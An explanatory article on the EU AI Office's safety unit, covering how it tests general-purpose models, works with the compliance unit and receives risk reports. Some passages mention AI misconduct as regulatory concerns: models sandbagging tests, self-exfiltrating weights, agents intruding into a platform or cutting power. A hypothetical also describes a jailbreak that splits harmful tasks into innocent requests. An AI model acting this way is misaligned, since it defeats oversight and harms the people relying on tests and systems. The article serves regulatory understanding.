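# The AI safety unit inside a regulator: its work, and how it differs from compliance teams and AI safety institutes

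## What is an AI safety unit inside a regulator?

An AI safety unit inside a regulator is a team of technical specialists who study and test advanced AI models for a public authority with legal power over the companies that make them. The European Union has had one since 2024 in the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against the developers of general-purpose AI models and of some AI systems. In July 2026 the Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the safety unit at 36 in the same week, so the exact headcount is a little uncertain.

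Either way, about half of the Office works in one of those two teams. Several other governments test advanced models through an AI safety institute, which normally cannot compel or punish a developer. In Brussels, the same authority employs the people who test a model and those who prepare a fine against its developer. How useful this is depends on what the testers can find out and what the authority can do with their findings.

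### Regulators, rules, standards and tests

A regulator is a public body with legal power to supervise an industry. It can demand documents, order changes and impose penalties. For example, a toy safety authority can have a dangerous toy taken off the shelves. A rule is a binding legal duty, such as the duty to keep choking hazards out of toys for children under three.

A technical standard is a document that turns such a duty into something people can measure. Experts in a standards body usually write it. The European toy standard describes a small test cylinder, roughly the width of a toddler's throat, and any loose part that fits inside it fails. Some European standards, called harmonised standards, also have a legal effect, so if a manufacturer follows one, the authorities presume that the product meets the rule. Compliance means meeting the rule. The toy maker complies by keeping small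 parts out of the toy, and shows it by testing each part in the cylinder and keeping the results for an inspector.

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. A tester might give the model access to a mock company network with known security holes and count how many it exploits. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which providers of general-purpose models can voluntarily follow to show that they meet the AI Act, defines the term loosely as covering "a range of methods used in assessing systemic risks of models". Companies that sign the code accept that their methods will often have to match at least the state of the art, which changes over time, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out.

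The toy inspector already has a standard test, the cylinder, but many of the dangers that people fear from advanced AI have no agreed equivalent yet, so somebody has to design one. This is presumably why the first task in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) is to develop tools, methodologies and benchmarks for evaluating what general-purpose models can do, especially very large ones with systemic risks.

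### What the AI Act requires of model providers

The AI Act separates models from systems. A model is the trained program itself, while a chatbot or recruitment tool built on it is a system. The rules for systems depend on how people use them. The rules for general-purpose models apply whatever the final use, according to the European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*.

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. As a rough guide, one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at its start) describes models with at least a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision, in which the model learns to predict parts of the data from other parts.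 Large models that generate text, images, audio or video are typical examples. The provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market, for money or for free. A company in California becomes a provider under the Act when it offers its model in the EU.

Some of these models carry what the Act calls systemic risk, a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day or from others with an equivalent impact. The Commission's examples are a model that makes it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons, and an autonomous model that people fail to keep under control.

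Nobody can read a risk of this sort straight off a model, so the law starts from a proxy: the amount of computation that went into training. The threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations, that is, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. Above the threshold there is a legal presumption that the model has "high-impact capabilities", and with them systemic risk, as the official summary in the European Commission's *Article 51* sets out. A common rule of thumb shows what size of model this catches. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about

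6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations,

which is just over the line. The Commission's questions and answers put the cost of a training run at the threshold in the tens of millions of euros, on a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI.

A provider may challenge the presumption by arguing, from the model's actual capabilities, that it presents no systemic risk despite exceeding the computation threshold, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm commentary. The Commission may designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office and national authorities. The criteria for designation include capability evaluations, the number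 of users and the model's access to tools. The Commission may also adjust the threshold as the technology changes.

Computation is useful as a trigger because the provider can know the figure early. Companies plan and reserve computing capacity well before a training run ends, so the Act gives them two weeks to notify the Commission once a model reaches the threshold or they know that it will. Computation is a much weaker measure of danger. Two models trained with the same amount of it can differ a good deal in what they can do, and a smaller model may become risky because millions of people use it or because someone connects it to software that lets it act. The Commission therefore needs staff who can answer technical questions about a model, both when a provider brings a challenge and when the Commission considers using its power to designate.

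The duties themselves come in two layers. Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. Each must:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request
- give the companies that build on the model the information they need
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

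Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters and other key information are exempt from the first two of these duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, and to assess and mitigate the systemic risks it may pose, including those that arise during development. The AI Office expects its discussions with these providers to begin at that stage. Providers must also track, document and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The duties for general-purpose models kept their earlier start date (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

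The two articles require different kinds of supervision. A lawyer can check whether a company has a copyright policy and has published a summary. It is much harder to check whether the company looked hard enough for signs that its model could help someone make a pathogen. If a test finds nothing, the model may be harmless or the test may have been too weak, and judging which requires the expertise to run such a test.

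### The AI Office and its units

The European Commission founded the AI Office by its decision of 24 January 2024, before the EU had formally adopted the AI Act. It placed the Office inside DG CONNECT, its department for digital policy, and made it subject to that department's annual management plan. The Office is therefore part of the Commission's civil service, not an independent agency. Its tasks under the founding decision include investigating possible infringements, conducting evaluations and "assisting in the preparation of decisions of the Commission", but the Commission itself makes the binding decisions.

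The unit structure followed a few months later. The Commission announced it on 29 May 2024 and it took effect on 16 June. Kroet, in *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*, described the new Office as a restructuring of an existing part of the Commission that already dealt with AI. There were five units at first, and by the Office's first anniversary a sixth, for health and life sciences, had joined them, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*. The present list, from the European Commission's *European AI Office* page, with the tasks that the Commission gave the first five at the launch, is:

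- **Regulation and Compliance**, which coordinates the uniform application of the AI Act with the member states and contributes to investigations and sanctions
- **AI Safety**, which deals with the risks and the testing of very capable general-purpose models
- **Excellence in AI and Robotics**, which funds research and development
- **AI for Societal Good**, which runs international projects in areas such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis
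- **AI Innovation and Policy Coordination**, which oversees the EU's AI strategy and encourages businesses to adopt the technology
- **AI in Health and Life Science**, the later addition.

So the Office has a promotional side as well as a policing one, and most of its units are on the promotional side.

Two advisers work alongside the units. One handles international affairs. The other is the Lead Scientific Adviser, whose job advertisement described a particular focus on testing and evaluating general-purpose models "in close collaboration with the 'Safety Unit'" (quoted in Euronews, 2025). The post went to Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

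The providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market, but enforcement began only on 2 August 2026. In the year between, a provider could be in breach of the Act, but the Commission could not yet open a formal investigation, order corrective measures or impose a fine. The Office sent its first formal requests for information about three weeks after enforcement began, on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further details about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. This short period is the only evidence so far of how the unit performs as part of a regulator with its full powers.

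### What the Commission says the safety unit does

The European Commission's launch announcement, *Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership*, listed three tasks for the safety unit: identifying the systemic risks of very capable general-purpose models, possible measures to mitigate them, and approaches to evaluation and testing. That description would fit a research group, and it doesn't include investigating companies. The announcement mentioned sanctions only for the Regulation and Compliance unit.

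Later descriptions are broader. A vacancy notice from the end of 2024 added implementation of the rules on general-purpose models and participation in the Office's international work (European Commission, 2024). According to a notice for a post in the unit itself (European Commission, 2025), the unit develops testing protocols, assesses the capabilities and risks of models, and works directly with leading providers on compliance. It monitors whether companies keep to the Code of Practice and leads the design of model cards, which are short structured descriptions of a model. It also prepares Commission decisions to request documents and information, investigates possible violations, and responds when the scientific panel sends an alert about a systemic risk.

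According to this source, the staff who understand the tests also help decide what the Commission should demand from a company. The source is a job advertisement for an administrative assistant and has no legal force, so it should be read with some caution. A separate notice for the compliance unit, also from the European Commission (2025), supports the main point that the two units enforce the rules on general-purpose models together. The founding decision assigns tasks to the Office as a whole and names no units, so the Commission can change how the units divide the work through an internal reorganisation.

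Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The unit's head, Matthieu Delescluse, instead came with two decades in digital policy. Bertuzzi (2025) reported his appointment in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*.

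The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a recruitment call from July of that year, gives a more detailed picture of the work. The Office wanted technology specialists who would build benchmarks, carry out evaluations of models and systems, and investigate possible infringements in case teams with lawyers and policy staff. Among the skills it sought were:

- red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses
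- interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model
- the protection of model weights, the files that hold a model's trained parameters
- knowledge of particular dangers, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

The call covered both the safety and compliance units, so some of these specialists may work alongside the lawyers in the compliance unit.

### How common is the arrangement?

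The EU's unit may not be the only one of its kind, but similar units are hard to identify by name. A data-protection or communications authority may have a technology team that examines AI models without "safety" in its title, and a unit called "AI safety" may only write guidance. A comparable unit would test general-purpose models itself and belong to a body with powers over their providers. The EU's unit formally meets both conditions, but there is no firm count of how many others do.

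The European Commission had a related team before the AI Office existed. Researchers at its European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency study the algorithms of large online platforms and support the enforcement of EU platform law. Under its founding decision, the AI Office must work with this centre on evaluating and testing general-purpose models. It is also not unusual for regulators in older industries to have their own scientists. For example, the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, has a research office.

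## How is its work divided from standards and compliance work?

The AI Office's job advertisements are the best public account of who does what there, because each one opens with a short description of the hiring unit. The wording varies, but the division of work is fairly consistent. The compliance unit handles the AI Act as a whole, the safety unit handles the technical side of general-purpose models, and the two enforce the rules on those models together.

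### The mission of each unit

The compliance unit's aim is "comprehensive, timely and uniform implementation of the AI Act", according to a job notice for a team leader in the unit (European Commission, 2025). The unit prepares guidance and implementing acts, which are binding Commission measures that fill in the details of a law. It runs the secretariat of the AI Board, where the member states coordinate how they apply the Act, and it works with the national authorities that supervise most AI systems. It also runs a service desk for companies and follows the work on standards, and it helped organise the drafting of the Code of Practice.

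By December 2025 the compliance unit also managed the review of Annex III, the part of the Act that lists high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and handled the rules on prohibited practices, according to another notice from the European Commission (2025). The notice states that the unit "contributes to investigations" and "administers sanctions".

At the end of 2024, the European Commission described the safety unit as covering the "technological aspects" of AI safety. A fuller description in a Commission notice (European Commission, 2025) ranges from testing protocols to preparing Commission decisions, but doesn't mention standards, the AI Board or national authorities. The unit wanted to hire an assistant who would file "documents related to enforcement", so it presumably keeps its own case records.

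The table shows the division of work described in these notices and the July 2026 recruitment call. Entries marked "inferred" are a reasonable reading of the notices but are not stated in them.

| Task | Lead unit | Staff skills | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules and guidance | Compliance | EU law, legislative drafting | Implementing acts, guidelines |
| Coordination with member states | Compliance | Law, policy, negotiation | AI Board meetings and sub-groups |
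| Standards for high-risk systems | Compliance | Product-safety law, some technical expertise | Standardisation requests, comments on drafts (inferred) |
| Testing of general-purpose models | Safety | Machine learning, red-teaming, cybersecurity, knowledge of particular dangers | Testing protocols, benchmarks, assessments of models |
| Monitoring of the Code of Practice | Safety | Risk assessment, auditing (inferred) | Questions to providers, internal assessments (inferred) |
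| Requests for information | Safety | Technical knowledge with legal support (inferred) | Draft Commission decisions |
| Investigations of model providers | Shared | Technical, legal and operational | Case files and findings (inferred) |
| Sanctions | Compliance | Law, especially enforcement procedure (inferred) | Draft decisions on fines (inferred) |

The Office puts its specialists into multidisciplinary case teams for investigations, as it planned from the start. It advertised technologist posts in early 2024, about two months before the Commission announced the units, and artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website run by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, described such teams in its account of those posts. Lawyers recruited through a call at the end of that year were to join the same teams.

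The European Commission's call of July 2026 shows how the work inside a case might be split. Technology specialists and legal officers investigate together, and some cases may be joint investigations with member states. Operations specialists sort messages from providers and flag inconsistencies or missed deadlines. Paralegals keep the case file in order and do a first review of the evidence. The call does not specify who leads a case team, or what happens when the technology specialists and legal officers disagree.

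### How a European standard comes about

Standards work is the part of the compliance unit's job that differs most from testing models. It follows a procedure that the EU has long used for products such as toys and lifts:

1. The Commission sends a formal request to European standards bodies. For AI these are CEN and CENELEC, two private associations whose members are the national standards bodies. The Commission made its first AI request in May 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act, and asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.
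2. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC drafts the text. Many of its experts work for companies. The national bodies then comment and vote.
3. The Commission checks the result against its request. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.
4. The reference creates the presumption of conformity. It extends only to the legal requirements that the standard covers, and an authority can still conclude otherwise if it has evidence.
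5. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the requirements. For most stand-alone systems the provider does this itself. Remote biometric identification and some other biometric systems need an independent body, known as a notified body, unless the provider has applied the relevant harmonised standards in full.

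A company doesn't have to use a harmonised standard. It may prove compliance another way, but then it has to make its own case, which the authority may not accept.

The compliance unit does not write the standards. In 2025 it sought a team leader to deal with CEN, CENELEC and the international body ISO, lead the AI Board's sub-group on standards, and supervise lawyers, policy officers and technical experts. The post required a law degree and at least five years of work with product-safety legislation. Someone with this background can tell whether a draft standard covers everything the law requires, but would not normally assess whether a language model can break into a computer network.

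General-purpose models don't go through conformity assessment. For now, their providers can use the Code of Practice to show compliance. Once a harmonised standard for such models exists, they can follow that instead and gain the presumption of conformity. A provider that uses neither must show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means.

### Why the high-risk rules had to wait

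The AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For a program that sorts job applications, it is unclear what level is appropriate, or for which groups of applicants the company should measure the error rate. A standard can specify both. If the duties start before the standard exists, every company has to guess, and authorities in different countries may judge the same product differently.

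The EU was heading towards roughly this position. CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules as part of the Digital Omnibus. Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association, explained to its members that the start date would depend on when standards and similar documents became available, with a final date of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems.

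The final law sets fixed dates for high-risk systems. Stand-alone systems, in areas such as employment, education and biometrics, must comply from 2 December 2027, and those built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law-firm briefing. This is sixteen months later than planned for stand-alone systems and a year later for most systems in products, which already had until August 2027 under the original Act.

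Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives as one reason for the delay that companies should have the standards and guidelines before the requirements apply. Danish Standards is Denmark's national standards body and has an obvious interest in presenting standards as important, but the Commission gave much the same explanation, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Omnibus also had other purposes, since it was part of a wider package to simplify EU digital law, and some of its changes have little to do with standards.

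Fixed dates help companies plan. They also mean the rules will start in December 2027 even if the standards are late again. The Commission could then fill gaps with common specifications, technical requirements that it adopts itself and that also create a presumption of conformity.

None of this delayed the duties for general-purpose models. Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice in under a year. The safety unit can therefore start work without waiting for CEN and CENELEC, but the code it uses to supervise companies is worded much more loosely than a standard.

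### More AI systems for the AI Office

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more to supervise. National authorities remain responsible for most AI systems, but the Office now has exclusive competence over many systems that a company builds on a general-purpose model from its own corporate group, typically a chatbot sold by the company that trained the underlying model. It also has exclusive competence over AI systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Under the original Act, the Office already had powers where the same provider developed both the model and the system, so the change partly extends an existing arrangement.

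The exceptions include AI in products that have their own safety laws, certain Annex III systems, and systems for law enforcement, border management and the courts. National authorities also keep oversight of certain systems used by financial institutions. The new competence applies from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital legislation. The Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados says providers of high-risk systems under this competence must report serious incidents directly to the Office.

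The vacancy notices do not assign these systems to either unit. The compliance unit seems the natural choice for questions about high-risk uses and prohibited practices, since it already handles both. But the July 2026 call sought technologists to evaluate systems as well as models in either unit. Both units could therefore work on a chatbot and its underlying model at the same time, with the compliance unit checking whether the chatbot meets the rules for systems and the safety unit assessing what the model can do.

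### Breach and danger

Roughly speaking, the compliance unit checks whether a provider has met a stated requirement, such as publishing a summary of its training content. The safety unit checks whether a model is dangerous in a way that no requirement yet describes. For example, a tester might find that a model sold as a programming assistant can combine several minor software flaws into a complete break-in, an ability that no article of the AI Act mentions.

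The two questions can have different answers. A provider that never wrote its technical documentation is in breach even if its model is harmless. A provider may also run every test that competent experts would have thought of, and if a new danger still appears six months after release, it would be hard to say that the provider was in breach on the day of release.

However, the separation is weaker for the most capable models. Article 55 requires their providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not give a closed list of those risks, so a danger that no specific rule describes can still fall under this duty. Once a tester finds the break-in ability, a lawyer can ask whether the provider should have found it and whether the provider must now address it. The legal question also depends on technical judgement about what counts as the state of the art, which the Act expects providers'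 evaluation methods to reflect.

The AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model either to check a provider's compliance, when the documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission may ask for mitigation measures. As worded, this power does not require a prior finding that the provider broke the law.

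The difference between testing and compliance work is clearest for models outside Article 55. Suppose a model trained with less than the threshold amount of computation is very good at finding software flaws. Its provider has no duty under that article to assess systemic risks until the Commission designates the model. A test could therefore give reason for alarm before the duty applies, while a compliance check finds everything in order.

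The units' missions are divided more by subject than by this contrast. The safety unit covers general-purpose models and their dangers, and the compliance unit covers the rest of the Act and its common procedures, with enforcement against model providers in the middle. The safety unit also does compliance work, because it monitors the Code of Practice, and the compliance unit employs technical experts for high-risk systems.

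### An example: are the safeguards good enough?

A hypothetical provider has a model that can write working attack code. The company has signed the Code of Practice and claims in its risk documentation that its safeguards against cyber misuse are adequate. It has trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added a filter that blocks suspicious answers. In its own tests, 2 out of 200 attempts got past both. The subject is realistic, since in July 2026 the Commission published an action plan on AI and cybersecurity with measures to evaluate advanced models, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* (2026).

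The safety unit reads the company's claim. This is well documented, since the unit's mission includes monitoring the Code and working directly with leading providers. A cybersecurity specialist would get the file, which is a safe inference because the July 2026 call was for people who can assess offensive cyber capabilities. The specialist would want to know how the company chose its 200 attempts and how hard its testers tried. If the documents leave this out, the safety unit prepares a Commission decision to request more information. That step is also documented, but the role of the lawyers who presumably check the draft is not.

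**Who tests it?** The safety unit would most likely do this also, because it develops testing protocols and assesses the capabilities and risks of models. A technologist from the compliance unit might take part too. Suppose the testers break each harmful task into small, innocent-looking requests and get working attack code in 30 out of 200 attempts, a failure rate of 15 per cent compared with the company's 1 per cent. This result applies to this model under these test conditions, and it doesn't yet establish that the company broke the law.

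**Who judges whether the law is met?** The Act sets no maximum failure rate, so a rate of 15 per cent is neither lawful nor unlawful in itself. Much depends on what the attack code can do. Code that copies a well-known attack on outdated software is less worrying than code that would let a beginner shut down a hospital network. The engineers can explain this difference and say whether other providers protect their models better. Lawyers have to decide what "mitigate" demands and whether the evidence would survive a challenge in court. According to the notices, both professions investigate infringements in the same case team. A compliance-unit notice from the European Commission (2026) adds that the unit's lawyers carry out compliance assessments and advise on the substance of the Act as well as on procedure. The case team probably reaches a joint view and passes it up to the heads of unit,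 but this is an inference from how such teams usually work.

Which unit drafts a decision probably depends on the kind of decision. The safety unit prepares requests for information and "other enforcement measures", and its notice gives only one example of those measures, the investigation of possible violations. The compliance unit, which administers sanctions, would more likely draft a fine. Neither unit's notice clearly covers an order to improve the filter, and it seems plausible that the two would draft it together.

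Enforcement is so recent that there is little practice to check this sequence against. The reading and testing steps are based on fairly explicit descriptions, but the later steps rely more on inference.

### From test results to guidance and standards

A result like this can be useful beyond the one case. If splitting up requests defeats the safeguards of four different companies, the Office has learned something about the method of protection they share. The safety unit could add the trick to its testing protocol for every new model. The compliance unit could then issue guidance stating, for example, that tests of safeguards should include harmful tasks spread over several requests, so that companies that had never heard of the problem would know what the Office expects.

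The trick might later enter a revised Code of Practice or a harmonised standard for general-purpose models. According to the notices, legal officers in both units may contribute to guidelines, codes and standards, and technology specialists contribute to policy for enforcing the Act. The notices contain no procedure for moving a finding from one unit to the other, so this route is inferred from those tasks.

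For some findings, the Office would have to publish the general lesson and withhold the specifics. A precise description of a successful attack could help people repeat it, and details about a company's filter may be trade secrets.

Standards pose a further difficulty because they take years to write and then carry the presumption of conformity. If a standard demanded a failure rate below 5 per cent on a fixed list of 200 attack attempts, providers would soon adjust their filters to that list. A model could then pass while remaining easy to misuse in unlisted ways, and the authority would still have to start from the presumption that its provider complies with whatever the standard covers. It would probably be wiser to standardise how companies carry out and document a test, such as how much effort testers must make and what they must record, and to leave the list of attacks to guidance that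 the Office can change more quickly.

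## How does the unit learn of a risk before it tests a model?

The safety unit is too small to test every model thoroughly, so it has to decide which models deserve attention and what to look for. Most of the information for that decision comes from developers, who send risk documents around the time they release a model and reports after something goes wrong. The unit can also hear from a developer's employees, from businesses that build on its model, and from the scientific panel.

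### What a provider sends around a release

Providers write the most detailed of these documents under the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice* (2025), which covers only models with systemic risk. Nine independent chairs and vice-chairs led the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

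A company that signs the chapter commits to writing a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages systemic risks across its models. The framework covers when the company tests a model during development, how much risk it accepts, and who is responsible for each decision. The company also writes a Model Report for each model, which applies the framework and explains why the company considers the model safe enough to release.

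First, the company must approve its framework internally, within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the computation threshold and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

The Model Report is due by the day the model goes on the market. A company may send it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company supplies an interim version straight away. The interim version must justify the release but can leave out the test results. The safety unit might therefore first see the detailed evidence three weeks after the public started using the model. The Code doesn't require the AI Office to approve a model before release.

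For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report every six months if the model has changed. It must update the report sooner if it has reason to think its justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident. If the company plans a change that would undermine the justification, such as giving the model powerful new tools, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change.

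### Risk tiers

Every signatory has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other systemic risks its model might pose.

For each of the four, the company defines risk tiers, which are measurable levels of what a model can do. At least one tier must lie above the model's present level. In the framework, the company describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

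For example, a provider might put a model in tier 1 for cyberattacks if it can exploit known flaws in outdated software, and in tier 2 if it can break into a small company's network without human help. At tier 2, the provider promises to give access only to customers it has vetted. Suppose its new model completes nine of the ten steps of the small-company attack. The model is still in tier 1, but the Code requires a safety margin that allows for tests that understate a model's abilities and for improvements after the assessment. The provider would therefore find it hard to justify using only tier 1 safeguards.

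If the company finds a risk unacceptable, it must not proceed until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again. However, the company itself defines the tiers and decides what is acceptable, as long as it gives reasons. Two companies could therefore set quite different thresholds. The safety unit receives the unredacted frameworks of all signatories, so it can notice when what one company calls tier 2 is what another calls tier 3.

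### What a technical reader can check

The Model Report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks and describe how the company ran and scored each test. A specialist would probably look first at elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability in a test. Under the *Code of Practice*, a company's testers must at least match what the relevant attackers could get out of the model. If the testers gave the model ten minutes and no tools for a task that a criminal group could let it work on for a week, their result probably understates what the model can do.

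A low score can also have other causes. The model may have refused a task it could do, so testers should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may have performed badly on purpose because it detected the test, which is known as sandbagging. Or the testers may have rushed. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, so the unit should question a report of a three-day test.

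The company must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This helps, but five is a small number. If a fault affects a share *p* of all test runs, the chance that at least one of *n* random samples shows it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose a software error cut the model off early in 10 per cent of the runs. Five samples would have about a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^5) of revealing the error, and fifty would have a more than 99 per cent chance. The AI Office may ask for more samples, and it would be sensible to do so routinely for the most worrying tests.

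The Code also lets a company skip the external evaluation and some other steps if it can argue that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that already counts as safe. The unit needs to check this argument, which relies partly on the new model scoring no higher on relevant benchmarks. If both models score 98 per cent on a benchmark that has become too easy, their equal scores are weak evidence that they are equally dangerous.

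### External evaluators

Without that shortcut, a signatory must have qualified external evaluators test the model alongside its own staff. The evaluators must not depend on the company financially, operationally or managerially. If the company searches early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint anyone qualified, it may go ahead without external evaluators. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

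After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the shortcut applies. It must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on responsible testing, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The safety unit can therefore compare some of the company's results with published work the company did not control.

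Independence is hard to judge, because an evaluator who hopes for another contract from the same company has a reason to be lenient. In July 2026 the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The experts suggested clarifications, including on how to score financial and managerial independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Office has called its position provisional.

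### Who signed, and who did not

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that signed the whole Code. xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign at all, as PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported in 2025.

Meta still has the same legal duties as the others, but it lacks the Code's ready-made way to show that it meets them. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies get if they prove compliance "through other methods".

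The main practical difference for the safety unit is timing. A non-signatory has not promised to provide a Model Report on release day, so the unit may have to work out what it needs and send a request for information. The unit will presumably still judge the company against the Code, but the company can argue that a different method is just as good. Even for signatories, the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

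### Serious-incident reports

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The *Code of Practice* also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including when someone steals a model's weights or the model itself copies them out.

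| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. An intrusion like that seems to belong in the five-day row.

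The deadline runs from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which can be long after the harm. The company has to report the harm even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused it. Signatories also have to search for incidents, for example in media reports and incident databases, and make it easy for users to report them. A company that keeps poor records may still learn late that its model was involved.

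The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its role. It also covers what the company has done and what it recommends the authorities do. Until the incident is resolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of the resolution and must include a root-cause analysis, with the inputs and outputs that led to the harm and any safeguards that failed.

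The root-cause analysis is the most useful part of the report for an engineer. Suppose an AI agent at an electricity company shuts down a control system and cuts off a town's power. If the report includes the agent's instructions, its permissions and the sequence of commands it issued, the unit can try to reproduce the failure. It can also check whether the Model Report covered this possibility and whether other companies' agents would do the same. An explanation such as "incorrect configuration by the customer" gives the unit little to investigate.

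Near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but did not, have no reporting deadline of their own. The unit may learn of them later, through a Model Report update or as a pattern in an incident report. This is arguably the biggest gap in the incident rules for a regulator that wants to learn of dangers early. If the electricity company's engineer had stopped the agent just in time, the technical lesson would have been much the same, but the safety unit might have heard of it months later or not at all.

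### Employees and business customers

The AI Office launched a whistleblower tool at the end of November 2025, a few months after the chairs of the Code's safety chapter publicly called for a dedicated channel. Employees, contractors, shareholders and board members of a provider can use it to report suspected breaches anonymously and attach documents. A secure inbox lets the Office ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is.

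According to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days and decides within fourteen whether the matter is within its powers. The whistleblower should hear about any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Pingen also noted that the EU's legal protection against retaliation would cover reports of AI Act breaches only from 2 August 2026. Before then, whistleblowers had to rely mostly on confidentiality.

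An insider can supply what a company might leave out of its Model Report, such as a test it ran but did not mention, or an internal warning that managers overruled. A technical reader can check whether an attached test log is consistent with the published results and ask through the inbox which version of the model it came from. An anonymous claim without documents is harder to use, but it may still help the unit decide which records to request.

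Companies that build products on someone else's model (downstream providers) can use a separate channel to complain to the Commission if they believe the model's provider has broken its duties under Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act. They must explain why they qualify, give reasons, and email a signed form. According to PPC Land, the channel's privacy statement lists units A.2 (compliance) and A.3 (safety) as jointly responsible for the data, so both presumably handle the complaints.

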